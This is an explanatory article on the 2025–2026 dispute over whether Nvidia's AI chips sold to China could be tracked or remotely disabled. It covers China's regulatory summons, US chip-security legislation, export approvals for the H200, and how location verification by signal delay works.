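# State distrust of AI chips that a foreign power could disable remotely

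## What is a remote off switch in an AI chip, and who is arguing about it?

On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned the American company Nvidia to explain security risks in the H20, an AI chip designed for the Chinese market. According to Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025), the regulator cited US lawmakers who wanted tracking functions in exported chips, and American experts who had said that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. Nvidia denied that anyone could access or control its chips remotely.

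A remote off switch, or kill switch, is a mechanism that lets someone other than a chip's owner disable the chip. It doesn't have to be secret, since a government could require one by law and publish the details. A backdoor is a hidden way for an outsider to reach or control a device. The outsider might use it only to read data, without switching anything off. The Chinese regulator asked Nvidia about hidden access, while much of the American debate is about controls that a law would impose openly.

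### AI chips and the states that depend on them

An AI chip is a processor built to train or run large AI models. This work is mostly simple arithmetic repeated a huge number of times, so the chip performs many operations in parallel and exchanges data with its memory very quickly. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists these features among those that distinguish AI chips from the graphics processors in home computers. Operators usually install AI chips by the thousand in data centres. Low-level software called firmware starts and controls each chip. The maker can normally update the firmware after the sale, which is one reason a buyer may wonder whether the maker keeps some influence over the chip after delivery.

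Nvidia designs its chips and pays a very small number of other companies to manufacture them. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) lists the suppliers: TSMC in Taiwan fabricates almost all advanced processors and dominates the packaging step that joins processor and memory; SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory; and ASML in the Netherlands is the only company that builds the machines that print the finest circuits. A new designer has to win capacity from the suppliers that already serve Nvidia and persuade developers to leave the software they have written for Nvidia's chips, and few firms manage both.

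Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measured the bottlenecks with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of every seller's percentage share of a market. A market with a single seller scores 10,000, and US competition agencies treat anything above 1,800 as highly concentrated. Leading-edge lithography scores 10,000, advanced packaging 8,100 (the square of one firm's 90 per cent share) and high-bandwidth memory 4,174. The use of frontier AI models scores about 1,150. Akimitsu argues that a rise in the price of an upstream input barely changes the cost of the finished product, so the real danger is losing the input altogether.

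A state that buys its AI chips abroad can lose access to them in two ways. If the supplier's government bans further sales, the state's existing data centres keep running, and it has some time to look for substitutes. If someone abroad can disable installed chips, the state could lose capacity it has already paid for, possibly overnight. China had a lot at stake in both cases. Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025) reported that China brought Nvidia $17 billion, or 13 per cent of its total sales, in the financial year to January 2025.

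### Four powers over a chip

In the public debate, people conflate four things an outsider might be able to do to a chip: locate it, observe its work, limit what it may do, and disable it.

Locating a chip is the most modest of these. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its data-centre chips would have to prove where the hardware is, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Makes GPU Location Checks Mandatory for Non-US AI Cloud Providers*. Location verification covers any method of confirming where an exported chip is, including sending an inspector to look. The electronic method debated in the United States times a signal between the chip and a trusted server. Because no signal travels faster than light, a fast reply shows that the chip is within a certain distance of the server. The method also requires attestation, a cryptographic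 proof of which chip replied and what firmware it runs. Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank, told Reuters that the timing method would locate a chip only to the level of a country.

Chips already produce telemetry (data on their own state and use), which operators rely on to prevent overheating and predict failures. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), Nvidia's H100 chip has counters for arithmetic operations, memory accesses, power use and traffic to other chips. A cloud company can use this kind of data to tell that a customer is training an AI model, without reading the model itself. Ansari cites classifiers that identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten types of model, but only where users cooperated. Nobody has systematically tested the classifiers on users who disguise their work.

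A limit restricts a chip but leaves it running. One proposal, in Belfield (2025), *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, is to restrict how chips connect to one another, so that exporters could sell them to countries that would not be allowed the normal version. The H20 is also limited in a sense, because Nvidia lowered its performance to stay within US rules, but that limit is fixed in the design and gives nobody continuing control over the buyer. A limit that someone can tighten after delivery is politically different. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) describes programmable devices that would enforce rules agreed among several states and would not perform functions that those rules disallow.

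A chip could be disabled by a command sent from outside, but the proposals more often use an operating licence, a signed, time-limited permission without which the chip stops working or slows down. In the version Belfield describes, a small additional processor on the chip needs a continuing supply of signed certificates from another party. Disconnecting the data centre from the internet may block a shutdown command, but a licensed chip will still stop unless a new permission arrives by some other route. Geofencing locates a chip and limits it or shuts it down outside an approved area.

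An outsider who can locate or observe a chip gets information about it, but can control it only with some way to limit or disable it. The two abilities are easy to confuse. Sharma (2026), in *'Kill switch'*, a newspaper column on the chip dispute, writes that chipmakers can shut chips down through their tracking systems, and then explains, correctly, that telemetry alone shuts nothing down, because some other function in the chip or its firmware has to act on the data. The timing method is limited in the same way. It can reveal smuggling after the fact but cannot cut off the chip, as the Israeli news site ynet noted in *מה אנבידיה לא מספרת?* in November 2026.

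### Which power each side meant

The Chinese regulator raised concerns about locating and disabling chips, but did not mention limiting them. It based its notice on what Americans had said about Nvidia's technology. Ten days earlier, China's Ministry of State Security had raised the concern about observation, warning that foreign manufacturers could use backdoors to switch on cameras and microphones or collect data, according to Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025).

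Some of what American legislators wanted went further than the text of the Senate's bill. Bill Foster, an Illinois congressman who once worked as a particle physicist, told Reuters in early May 2025 that he wanted rules to track exported chips and to prevent unlicensed ones from starting up. The Chinese regulator later named the same two capabilities, locating and disabling. The Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025), introduced on 8 May, required only location verification. It left the rest to a study, which would cover ways to check a chip's workload and ways to "modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips, a phrase the bill does not define. A critical analysis from the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*, takes it to cover both reduced performance and a kill switch.

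Lawmakers have since separated the two ideas further. In early December 2026, congressional leaders were preparing to attach the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill, as Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. Foster planned a separate bill for 2027 that would require an active licence to run a chip, according to ynet.

In August 2025, Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, wrote in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that the company's chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". He accepted diagnostics and performance monitoring if the user knew and consented. He said very little about location tracking, remarking only that a phone owner's option to find a lost phone is no model for a hardware control. The post therefore answered the regulator's question about remote shutdown far more directly than its question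 about tracking. Nvidia later decided to demand location checks from foreign cloud companies. That decision does not contradict what Reber wrote about kill switches, but it makes the company's consent principle harder to apply, because customers must now agree to the checks in order to do business.

### US export limits up to July 2025

The United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and added more restrictions in October 2023. The rules use performance thresholds to decide which chips need permission. Ansari points out that the rules depend on verifying who uses a chip after its sale and on detecting diversion through third countries, but provide no way to do either. Reports of large-scale smuggling followed, and location verification is an attempt to fill this gap.

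Nvidia designed the H20 in late 2023 to comply with the rules. 德正 (2025), writing for Deutsche Welle's Chinese service, reported that the chip had 15 to 30 per cent of the H100's performance and made up 80 per cent of Nvidia's revenue in China. In April 2025 the Trump administration blocked sales of the H20 to China as well. It reversed the decision in July, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced the reversal in Beijing. The summons came about two weeks later.

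The reversal was unpopular in Congress. Tang (2025), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops*, quotes a group of Democratic senators who argued that the H20 gave China capabilities that Chinese chips could not, and a Republican committee chairman who wanted to keep the ban. Geopolitechs noted that the administration's AI Action Plan, published the week before the summons, recommended exploring location verification to keep advanced chips out of "countries of concern".

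A location check aimed at smugglers would reveal nothing improper about an H20 that a Chinese company had bought legally, because the chip would be where the US government had allowed it to go. But the events of April to July showed Chinese buyers how quickly Washington could withdraw that permission and restore it. If the chips had an off switch, a withdrawal could disable those already delivered as well as stopping future shipments.

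### Export enforcement and AI safety

Foster wanted to stop unlicensed chips from starting so that export rules would work. Some AI safety researchers propose similar hardware to halt AI development that could cause a catastrophe. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that governments could monitor the location and use of chips to prevent dangerous AI activity. Belfield suggests that a group of chip-producing states, under an agreement modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, could require location verification, networking limits and remote enforcement in the most advanced chips. Ansari also reviews a proposal by Ramiah and colleagues for a "Global Compute Pause Button", which combines caps on computation with licences and a register of chips.

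The same mechanism could serve both purposes. A chip with an operating licence checks whether a signature is valid, and the check is the same whether the signer refused to sign because the chip was found in the wrong country or because its owner had begun a training run that a treaty prohibits. Either use would be a cross-border off switch, which lets a party in one state halt AI hardware in another.

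Uses of the switch differ in who decides, on what grounds, and whose chips are subject to the decision. In export enforcement, the exporting government decides, and its own data centres are unaffected. A government could use a switch in the same one-sided way on safety grounds. But a treaty against dangerous AI work would also have to bind the country that designs the chips, or other states would have little reason to see it as a safety measure. The treaty would also have to name the key holders, the parties whose authorisation counts towards using the switch or renewing a licence.

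The Senate bill covered more than smuggling. Its study of additional mechanisms was to consider what would serve "any national security or foreign policy objective of the United States" that the Secretary of Commerce thought appropriate. That wording would cover stopping another country's AI project, whether the project was reckless or successful.

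## What did China allege about Nvidia's H20, and did it mean it?

### The regulator's notice

The Cyberspace Administration's notice of 31 July 2025 was only a few sentences long. In the English translation by Geopolitechs, the agency began by claiming that someone had recently "exposed" serious security issues in Nvidia's chips, but it did not say who. Xinhua, the state news agency, was more cautious in its English report and wrote only of alleged risks.

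The regulator then gave two grounds for concern. One was that American lawmakers had called for "tracking and positioning" functions in advanced chips sold abroad, which was true and easy to check. Trivium China's *CAC targets Nvidia’s H20 chip over “backdoor” concerns* (2025) links the remark to Bill Foster's proposal of May 2025, and Deutsche Welle's Chinese service linked it to the Senate bill of the same month. Neither proposal had become law. Both showed what Washington might require of future chips, but they were not evidence about the H20s already in Chinese data centres.

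The other ground was that American AI experts had disclosed that Nvidia's technologies for tracking and remote shutdown "have matured", in Xinhua's wording. The regulator named no expert and cited no publication. Some English-language readers saw a stronger claim in *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025), which quotes a press report that the experts had revealed that the chips "have location tracking" and can be shut down remotely. A company can have a mature technology without building it into a particular product, so on Xinhua's wording, the regulator did not assert that the H20 contained either function.

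The regulator cited the "relevant provisions" of three laws, on cybersecurity, data security and personal information, without naming specific articles. Geopolitechs identified the likely ones as Article 56 of the Cybersecurity Law, Article 44 of the Data Security Law and Article 64 of the Personal Information Protection Law. All three let an authority summon a company when it discovers a significant risk. In legal terms, the regulator was therefore claiming to have already found a risk, although the only evidence it offered was what Americans had said. Two of the articles fit a chip seller only loosely, because Article 56 covers network operators and Article 64 covers companies that process personal information, while Nvidia sells processors that its customers run in their own data centres.

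Finally, the regulator required Nvidia to explain the "vulnerabilities and backdoors" in the H20 and submit supporting material, but didn't specify what material would be enough. It published no technical findings, described no test or incident, and identified no faulty firmware. The personal information law would have let it order an audit by an outside professional body, but it didn't order one in the notice. Nvidia issued its denial the same evening.

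A summons is not normally a penalty under Chinese law. Geopolitechs put the maximum fine for a company at 500,000 yuan (about $70,000), which is trivial beside Nvidia's $17 billion of sales in China in its previous financial year. The serious threat was a formal cybersecurity review. The same regulator opened one into Micron, the American memory-chip maker, on 31 March 2023 and announced on 21 May that Micron had failed. Some operators of critical infrastructure then had to remove Micron's products from their supply chains, and private companies became wary of the firm too. In the H20 case, officials had not yet mentioned a review, and their notice included no instruction to stop using the chip. If the regulator had believed that a foreign power could switch off Chinese data centres, it would probably have at least warned the people who ran them.

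### What state media added

The next day, a commentary under the name of the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, asked, "Nvidia, how can I trust you?" It called on Nvidia to produce "convincing security proofs" to regain the market's trust, according to a Reuters report carried by teiss, *China state media says Nvidia must provide 'security proofs' to regain trust*. News organisations around the world treated the commentary as a message from the party leadership.

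The *People's Daily* never printed the commentary on Nvidia, according to the China Media Project, which studies the Chinese press. The paper's commentary section posted it on WeChat with a video, and Meng Fanzhe, the young editor who wrote it, signed off as "your Party newspaper commentary guy". Commentaries that state the leadership's consensus carry the formal byline "*People's Daily* commentator", which Meng did not use. The China Media Project compares the post to the work of the *Global Times*, a combative offshoot of the paper that often attacks foreign targets while the parent paper stays calm. On this account, the post is good evidence that officials wanted to make Nvidia uncomfortable, but poor evidence that the leadership had concluded the chip was compromised.

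Yuyuan Tantian, a WeChat account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, published a more detailed attack on 10 August. According to Schneider and Zhang's *H20 Hate From Official China*, it described several ways someone could build a backdoor. In hardware, someone could set the chip to shut down when a physical condition crossed a threshold, or could alter the bootloader, the code that runs first when a chip starts. In software, an update to CUDA, the Nvidia programming platform that developers depend on, could carry a hidden vulnerability. Neither Schneider and Zhang's summary nor the Reuters report in The Standard, *Chinese state media says Nvidia H20 chips not safe for China*, mentions any evidence that Nvidia had built a backdoor.

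Much of the article criticised the H20's performance rather than alleging backdoors. Yuyuan Tantian said the chip could not meet the needs of training models with a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns). It also said the chip managed only 0.37 trillion operations per second per watt, compared with 0.5 to 1.0 trillion for other advanced chips. China's economic planning agency had asked data centres in July 2024 to reach internationally advanced levels of energy efficiency by 2030, so buyers had an official-sounding reason to look elsewhere. The H20 was weak largely because of the US export rules. The article ended by reminding consumers that they had "the option not to buy it", which is advice one might give about a disappointing product and is strangely mild for a warning about sabotage.

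Schneider and Zhang argue that the Ministry of State Security's warning, the summons and the CCTV-linked article together must reflect a decision made above any one ministry. That may be right, and it is compatible with the China Media Project's point about Meng's post. Senior officials can approve a campaign against a product for several reasons, and the coordination doesn't show which reason they had.

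### The trackers in server shipments

On 13 August, Reuters reported that US authorities had secretly placed location trackers in some shipments of AI servers that they thought likely to reach China illegally (full report in Maritime Professional's *Uncle Sam is Watching*, 2025). Two people with direct knowledge described the practice, and five others in the server supply chain knew of it. The shipments included Dell and Super Micro servers with Nvidia and AMD chips. In one 2024 case, a shipment of Dell servers had large trackers on the boxes and smaller ones in the packaging and inside the servers.

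American investigators have used trackers in this way for decades. In 1985 customs officers intercepted a crate of Hughes Aircraft equipment at a Houston airport and put a tracker in it. Fortune (2025) noted that putting trackers in chip shipments is relatively new. Agents sometimes get a warrant and sometimes only administrative approval, and they can act without the manufacturer's knowledge. Reuters could not establish how often they had done this with AI chips.

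Most of the report rests on anonymous sources, but a court document supports part of it. In an affidavit from a smuggling prosecution that same month, one alleged conspirator tells another to look carefully for a tracker on servers containing Nvidia H200s. Two China-based resellers told Reuters that they regularly searched diverted servers for them. Smugglers clearly expected to find trackers, however many there actually were.

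The Reuters report on the trackers does not show that the regulator was right about the H20, although Schneider and Zhang wrote that it proved China's security apparatus had been "onto something". The trackers were separate devices, some about the size of a smartphone, and none was part of an Nvidia chip. Reuters did not report that any of them could switch a server off. The authorities also chose shipments they suspected of breaking the law, while Chinese companies could buy the H20 legally. The report came out two weeks after the summons, so the trackers can only have influenced the regulator if Chinese officials already knew about them, as the resellers did.

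Even so, the trackers gave Chinese buyers a better reason for suspicion than anything in the regulator's notice. Nation Thailand's *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China* (2025) quotes Nvidia's response, "We don't install secret tracking devices in our products." Even if true, this offers buyers limited comfort, because a government agency may add something to the server after it leaves the factory. Dell said it was not aware of any government initiative to place trackers in its shipments.

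### Possible motives

Chinese officials may have campaigned against the H20 because they feared a real vulnerability, wanted an advantage in trade negotiations with Washington, or wanted Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips.

Schneider and Zhang think all three motives were present in different parts of the government. The security services generally dislike foreign technology and gain nothing from having American AI chips in the country. A public complaint could also push Nvidia to fight the tracking bills in Washington. The industry ministries wanted demand for Huawei's chips, and perhaps lower prices from Nvidia while Huawei was still increasing production. Diplomats did not want to owe the United States anything for allowing the H20 back into China. If China didn't want the chip, its return was no concession, and Beijing could save its own concessions on tariffs or rare earths for something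 it valued more, such as high-bandwidth memory or chipmaking equipment.

Schneider and Zhang infer these motives from what each body stood to gain, and they quote no official who confirmed them. But the motives suggest what to look for. If the aim was security, restrictions should concentrate on sensitive users. If it was bargaining, they should ease once Washington offers something better. If it was to promote domestic chips, restrictions on Nvidia should continue even for a chip that nobody has made allegations about, and should loosen only where Chinese supply falls short.

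### Timing, and what American officials said

*For Nvidia* (Chen, 2025) notes that the summons came two weeks after the Trump administration reversed its ban on the H20 and days after trade talks in Stockholm. This timing fits the bargaining explanation. Geopolitechs reported that China's commerce ministry denied that Washington had lifted the ban at China's request, which also fits.

The timing fits the other two explanations about as well. The White House had recommended exploring location verification only the week before the summons, which gave security officials something new to react to. A government that wanted to protect Huawei would also act when Huawei's strongest foreign competitor was about to return. According to Deutsche Welle's Chinese service, Reuters reported in the same week that Nvidia had ordered 300,000 H20 chipsets from TSMC. The two governments also negotiated so often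 in 2025 that a summons at almost any time would have fallen near a round of talks.

By then, American officials had given Beijing another reason to resist the chip. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent publicly described the H20 as a "fourth-generation" product that was not advanced, and said selling it could help hold back Huawei's growth in China. Geopolitechs observed that scepticism about the H20 rose sharply in China generally after these remarks, but did not claim that they caused the summons.

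Lutnick's remarks were insulting, but they also showed Chinese officials what the sales were for. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, likewise argued that sales of American chips would discourage Chinese companies such as Huawei from trying harder to catch up, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Trump’s green light for Nvidia chip sales to China* (2025). A Chinese planner who took this argument seriously would want to limit purchases of the H20 even if Nvidia proved that it contained no backdoor. The remarks therefore support the domestic-chip explanation more than the others, although wounded pride could have produced a similar response for a while.

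### The guidance to Chinese companies

Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025), citing anonymous sources, reported on 12 August that Chinese authorities had sent notices to a range of companies over several weeks that summer, discouraging them from using the H20. The guidance most strongly discouraged any use of the chip for government or national security work, by state enterprises or private companies.

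This is probably the best evidence that the security concern was real, because it is how a government would act if it thought a foreign chip might be unsafe but could not replace it everywhere. A shutdown or a leak would do the most harm in government systems, which need only a small part of the country's AI chips. On 21 July, in a general warning about foreign-made devices, the Ministry of State Security had similarly advised that people in key confidential posts could use domestic chips and operating systems. The Chinese government gave this advice privately as well as publicly, which makes it harder to dismiss as a show for American negotiators.

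But the notices also went to companies with no obvious connection to state secrets, and discouragement seems to have spread beyond the most sensitive work. A Chinese data-centre operator told the *Financial Times*, in a report that Schneider and Zhang cite, that buying H20s when domestic alternatives existed had become "politically incorrect". ETO's *NVIDIA's H20s under scrutiny* (2025), a digest of the Chinese technology press, includes an 18 August report that Tencent had enough processors, did not plan to buy H20s, and would rely on more efficient software and domestic chips. Tencent may have been sincere, or it may have been telling officials what they wanted to hear. The text of the notices is not public, so it is unclear whether the authorities warned commercial companies about backdoors or simply told them to buy Chinese.

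By December 2025 Nvidia had lost its entire share of the Chinese market, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*. This can only be true of new, legal sales, since Chinese companies still had Nvidia chips and smugglers were bringing in more. Tom's Hardware blames the American freeze on exports. The freeze explains the lost sales in spring 2025 better than those in autumn, because Washington had agreed in July to let Nvidia sell the H20 in China again. From then on, China's discouragement of purchases must account for at least some of the loss.

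### What happened to the H200

On 8 December 2025, after a meeting with Xi Jinping, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the much more powerful H200 to approved customers in China, with a 25 per cent fee for the US government. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) put the change into effect on 13 January. US officials would now consider each application on its merits instead of presuming it should be refused.

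The offer of the H200 amounted to a test of Beijing's motives. If China had complained about the H20 to get a better chip, it could now have one. But anyone who feared American tampering had more reason to worry than before, because each H200, though made by TSMC in Taiwan, had to pass through the United States for inspection before it could go to China. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the rule's conditions, which included third-party testing in the United States and a cap on shipments to China at half the number sold to American customers.

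Chinese officials treated the H200 mainly as an industrial planning issue. Tom's Hardware cites a report by The Information that the National Development and Reform Commission, which plans the economy, and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology met Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent to ask how many H200s they needed and for what. Two people at the meetings said regulators were considering import limits tied to domestic purchases. A company might have to show that it was also investing in chips from Huawei or Cambricon, another Chinese designer. That condition makes sense only as a way to build a market for Chinese suppliers, since it would do nothing to make an H200 safer.

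Between December 2025 and May 2026, companies asked to export 3.4 million chips to China, and the US Commerce Department approved 879,868, about a quarter. Mathur (2026) reports these figures in *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China*, citing records that the House Foreign Affairs Committee released in November 2026. The total covers AMD's MI325X as well as the H200. According to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026), the approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. Mathur reports that the records listed some orders, including Tencent's and Alibaba's, as "not shipped".

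Deliveries were far smaller and came late:

| Date | What reached China |
|---|---|
| May 2026 | The US had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy the H200, but Nvidia had delivered none. |
| July 2026 | A senior Commerce Department official told Congress that exports of the H200 had been "minimal". |
| August 2026 | Nvidia had shipped its first H200s but still forecast no data-centre revenue from China. |
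| Quarter to 25 October 2026 | Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed data-centre chips to China. |
| November 2026 | Several large Chinese internet companies had about 10,000 H200s each, and around 600,000 more were waiting in Hong Kong. Nvidia then stopped shipments. |

The official who testified in July was Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary responsible for export controls, as reported in The Standard's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*. The August forecast comes from Stan (2026), *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China*. The figures for Hong Kong come from a Reuters report in Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*.

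Some news outlets described the $2.4 billion as H200 revenue, but Financial Express points out that it covers every licensed product in Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H200, and that Nvidia did not break it down. It also can't include most of the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong, because selling them all for that sum would mean a price of $4,000 each, and such chips sell for several times as much. The $2.4 billion was about 2 per cent of Nvidia's revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*. In the financial year to January 2025, China had accounted for 13 per cent of Nvidia's sales across all products.

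Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026) reported that Nvidia's forecast for the following quarter assumed no revenue from data-centre processors in China. That can't be attributed entirely to Beijing. Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, gave no reason for stopping shipments. Jensen Huang had resigned the week before in a scandal that drew attention to the company's dealings with China (he later returned), and an analyst quoted by CBS News thought Nvidia was trying to reassure American regulators.

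The chips in Hong Kong are better evidence of what Beijing wanted, since they were already waiting when Nvidia stopped shipping. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, said China had largely refused to accept deliveries even before then, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). A Reuters report in Republic World explained the restrictions as an attempt to reduce dependence on American technology and did not mention backdoors.

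All this is strong evidence against the idea that Beijing attacked the H20 mainly to get better chips. Washington offered them, and Beijing left most of them in a warehouse. Beijing may still have been bargaining in a subtler way, by holding back imports so that it had something to offer when Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Security may also have played a part, because a country with fewer American chips has less to lose if somebody disables them. But the proposed link to purchases from Huawei and Cambricon has no good explanation except industrial policy.

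### Why Chinese companies still wanted Nvidia's chips

The companies' behaviour suggests that they worried much less than the regulator about a remote shutdown. In July 2025 the H20 outperformed most AI chips that Chinese manufacturers could produce in volume, and Chinese developers preferred Nvidia's software, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators criticize decision to resume Nvidia H20 GPU shipments to China*. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chaired the House committee on China, estimated that Huawei's manufacturing partner SMIC would make 200,000 Ascend 910B chips that year, while American companies planned to deploy more than 14 million AI processors. Moolenaar opposed the H20 sales, and his figure for SMIC assumes that output would stay at its 2024 level. But China would have been short of chips even if SMIC had made several times as many.

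This shortage affected DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI companies. In 2025 it delayed its R2 model after failing to train it on Huawei's chips, according to the *Financial Times* report that Schneider and Zhang cite. In a statement that December opposing the H200 sales, a group of US senators quoted DeepSeek as calling its lack of access to advanced American chips its "single biggest impediment" to competing with American firms (Lokmat Times, *Trump’s chip export move to China sparks bipartisan outcry*, 2025).

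Chinese companies also used Nvidia chips that they could not import legally. The Straits Times' *How the Nvidia scandal exposes Chinese access to US chips* quotes Lian Jye Su, chief analyst at the research firm Omdia, as saying in December 2026 that Chinese AI developers were still training their models on Nvidia's most advanced products. Some of these chips were smuggled in. Chinese companies rented others over the internet from foreign data centres. In the Malaysian state of Johor, a hub for such facilities, Chinese technology companies leased about 65 per cent of capacity, according to an S&P Global report cited in The Korea Times' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology*.

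A company that rents chips in Malaysia is more exposed to Washington than one that owns them in China. The US government can cut off a remote customer by changing its rules, without needing a kill switch in the chip, and it moved to do so in November 2026. Chinese companies accepted this risk because they needed the computing power. Their choice doesn't prove that the state's concern was insincere, since a ministry has to think about wartime and government secrets while a company has to release its next model. But it shows how much China would have given up by excluding Nvidia altogether in 2025, and why officials might discourage purchases without banning them. Schneider and Zhang had predicted that Beijing would relax its stance if Huawei's chips began to hold Chinese developers back. The batches of about 10,000 H200s that several companies obtained in 2026 are consistent with a limited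 relaxation.

Chinese alternatives have since improved. DeepSeek will reportedly train its next major model on Huawei chips, and Huawei said in September 2026 that its next-generation AI chip would be ready in the first quarter of 2027, nine months ahead of schedule. Each Chinese chip is still weaker, so companies have to install more of them and use more electricity. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times, thinks they can afford to, because electricity in China is cheap and the state subsidises the chips.

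China had a policy of replacing foreign chips before the dispute over the H20. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* describes Beijing's established pattern of restricting foreign companies' access to its market as Chinese companies become more capable. Free Malaysia Today reported that Stewart Baker, a former US National Security Agency official, called it "a delusion" to think the H200 would keep China dependent on American chips.

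The security concern was probably sincere in parts of the Chinese government, especially where the state might use the chips. But industrial policy explains more of what happened to Nvidia's sales, particularly of the H200. The two motives are hard to separate completely, because a country that depends on a rival's chips is vulnerable whether or not the rival can disable them remotely. The rival can also block sales, as Washington did with the H20 in April 2025. So even if Nvidia had proved conclusively to the regulator that the H20 had no backdoor, it might still have lost most of its Chinese business.

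## Can an AI chip be located or disabled from abroad?

The Chinese regulator claimed that Nvidia's tracking and remote-shutdown technology had matured. This was closer to the truth for tracking than for shutdown. By December 2026, Nvidia had a working tool for locating its chips, but it depended on the cooperation of the companies that ran them. Researchers had also published designs for chips that would need an outsider's permission to keep working, but these remained proposals. The established way to cut off a foreign user is for the company that runs the data centre to end the customer's access, without disabling the chip.

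### Location by signal delay

To locate a chip by signal delay, a verifier needs a landmark, which is a server at a known place, and a chip with its own secret cryptographic key. The server sends the chip a random number over the internet and starts a timer. The chip signs the number and sends it back. The server then stops the timer and checks the signature to confirm which chip replied. The number is new each time, so nobody can prepare the answer in advance. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, calls these messages pings.

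The reply time sets an upper limit on the chip's distance from the server. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond. If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the signal has covered at most 2,000 km in total, so the chip is at most 1,000 km away. As a formula:

maximum distance = 200 km per millisecond × round-trip time ÷ 2

Every millisecond of the round trip therefore adds 100 km to the limit. The chip is almost always closer than the limit, because cables rarely run straight and the chip needs time to compute its signature. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) also lists indirect routing and network congestion among the reasons delay is an unreliable guide to distance. All these delays can only make a chip look farther away than it is. But the 1,000 km figure assumes fibre all the way. A radio signal travels at nearly the full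 speed of light, about 300 km per millisecond, so the limit for any kind of connection would be 1,500 km.

A limit on a chip's distance from a server is useful only if it excludes the places where the chip isn't allowed. Suppose a company may use its chips in Singapore but not in mainland China. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 2 milliseconds, it is less than 200 km away. That rules out China, but not the Malaysian state of Johor, across a narrow strait. If the chip takes 40 milliseconds, it could be anywhere within 4,000 km, including Shenzhen and Shanghai. The slow reply doesn't prove that anyone smuggled the chip, because a congested network could have caused the delay.

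Using several landmarks narrows the area, since the chip must lie within the distance limit set by each one. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* suggests checking the result against what internet providers know about the layout of their networks. The basic technique is older than the export controls on AI chips. *Server Location Verification and Server Location Pinning* (2016) describes a prototype for confirming where a website's server is. The prototype picked three verifying computers around the claimed location, and each one timed the round trip to the server and to the other two. It also allowed for about 5 milliseconds of extra delay at the edges of the network, where connections are slower. An uncorrected 5 milliseconds in a round trip would add 500 km to the distance limit.

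Claims about how precisely a chip can be located vary widely. Tim Fist and *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) both describe country-level precision as typical. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the Chip Security Act, claims about 50 miles (80 km) in *The Chip Security Act*. By the formula above, a limit of 80 km requires a reply within 0.8 milliseconds, including the time the chip takes to sign. That is possible only with a landmark close to the data centre, and *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* also says that precision can be very high in that case. The disagreement is therefore largely about how many servers the verifier would install, and where.

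A location check can also be designed to reveal less about where the chip is. In one version that *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes, a secure device attached to the chip measures the delay itself and reports only that it is inside an allowed area. In another, the device delays its replies so that they only just confirm the right region. Data-centre owners might find these versions easier to accept, although the verifier would have to trust the device to measure honestly. Even the ordinary check, in which the verifier times the replies, reveals nothing about the chip's workload, as AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* points out.

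### Tests and costs of location checks

Much of the current debate goes back to proposals from 2024. That January, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published *Secure, Governable Chips*, in which Onni Aarne, Fist and Caleb Withers proposed building security features into AI chips so that governments could enforce rules on them after export. Aarne and Asher Brass then worked out the signal-delay method in IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, and concluded that chipmakers could soon introduce a software-only version. According to *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024), it was not then possible to know where an exported chip was or who owned it. In December 2024, CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* called the existing controls hard to target well.

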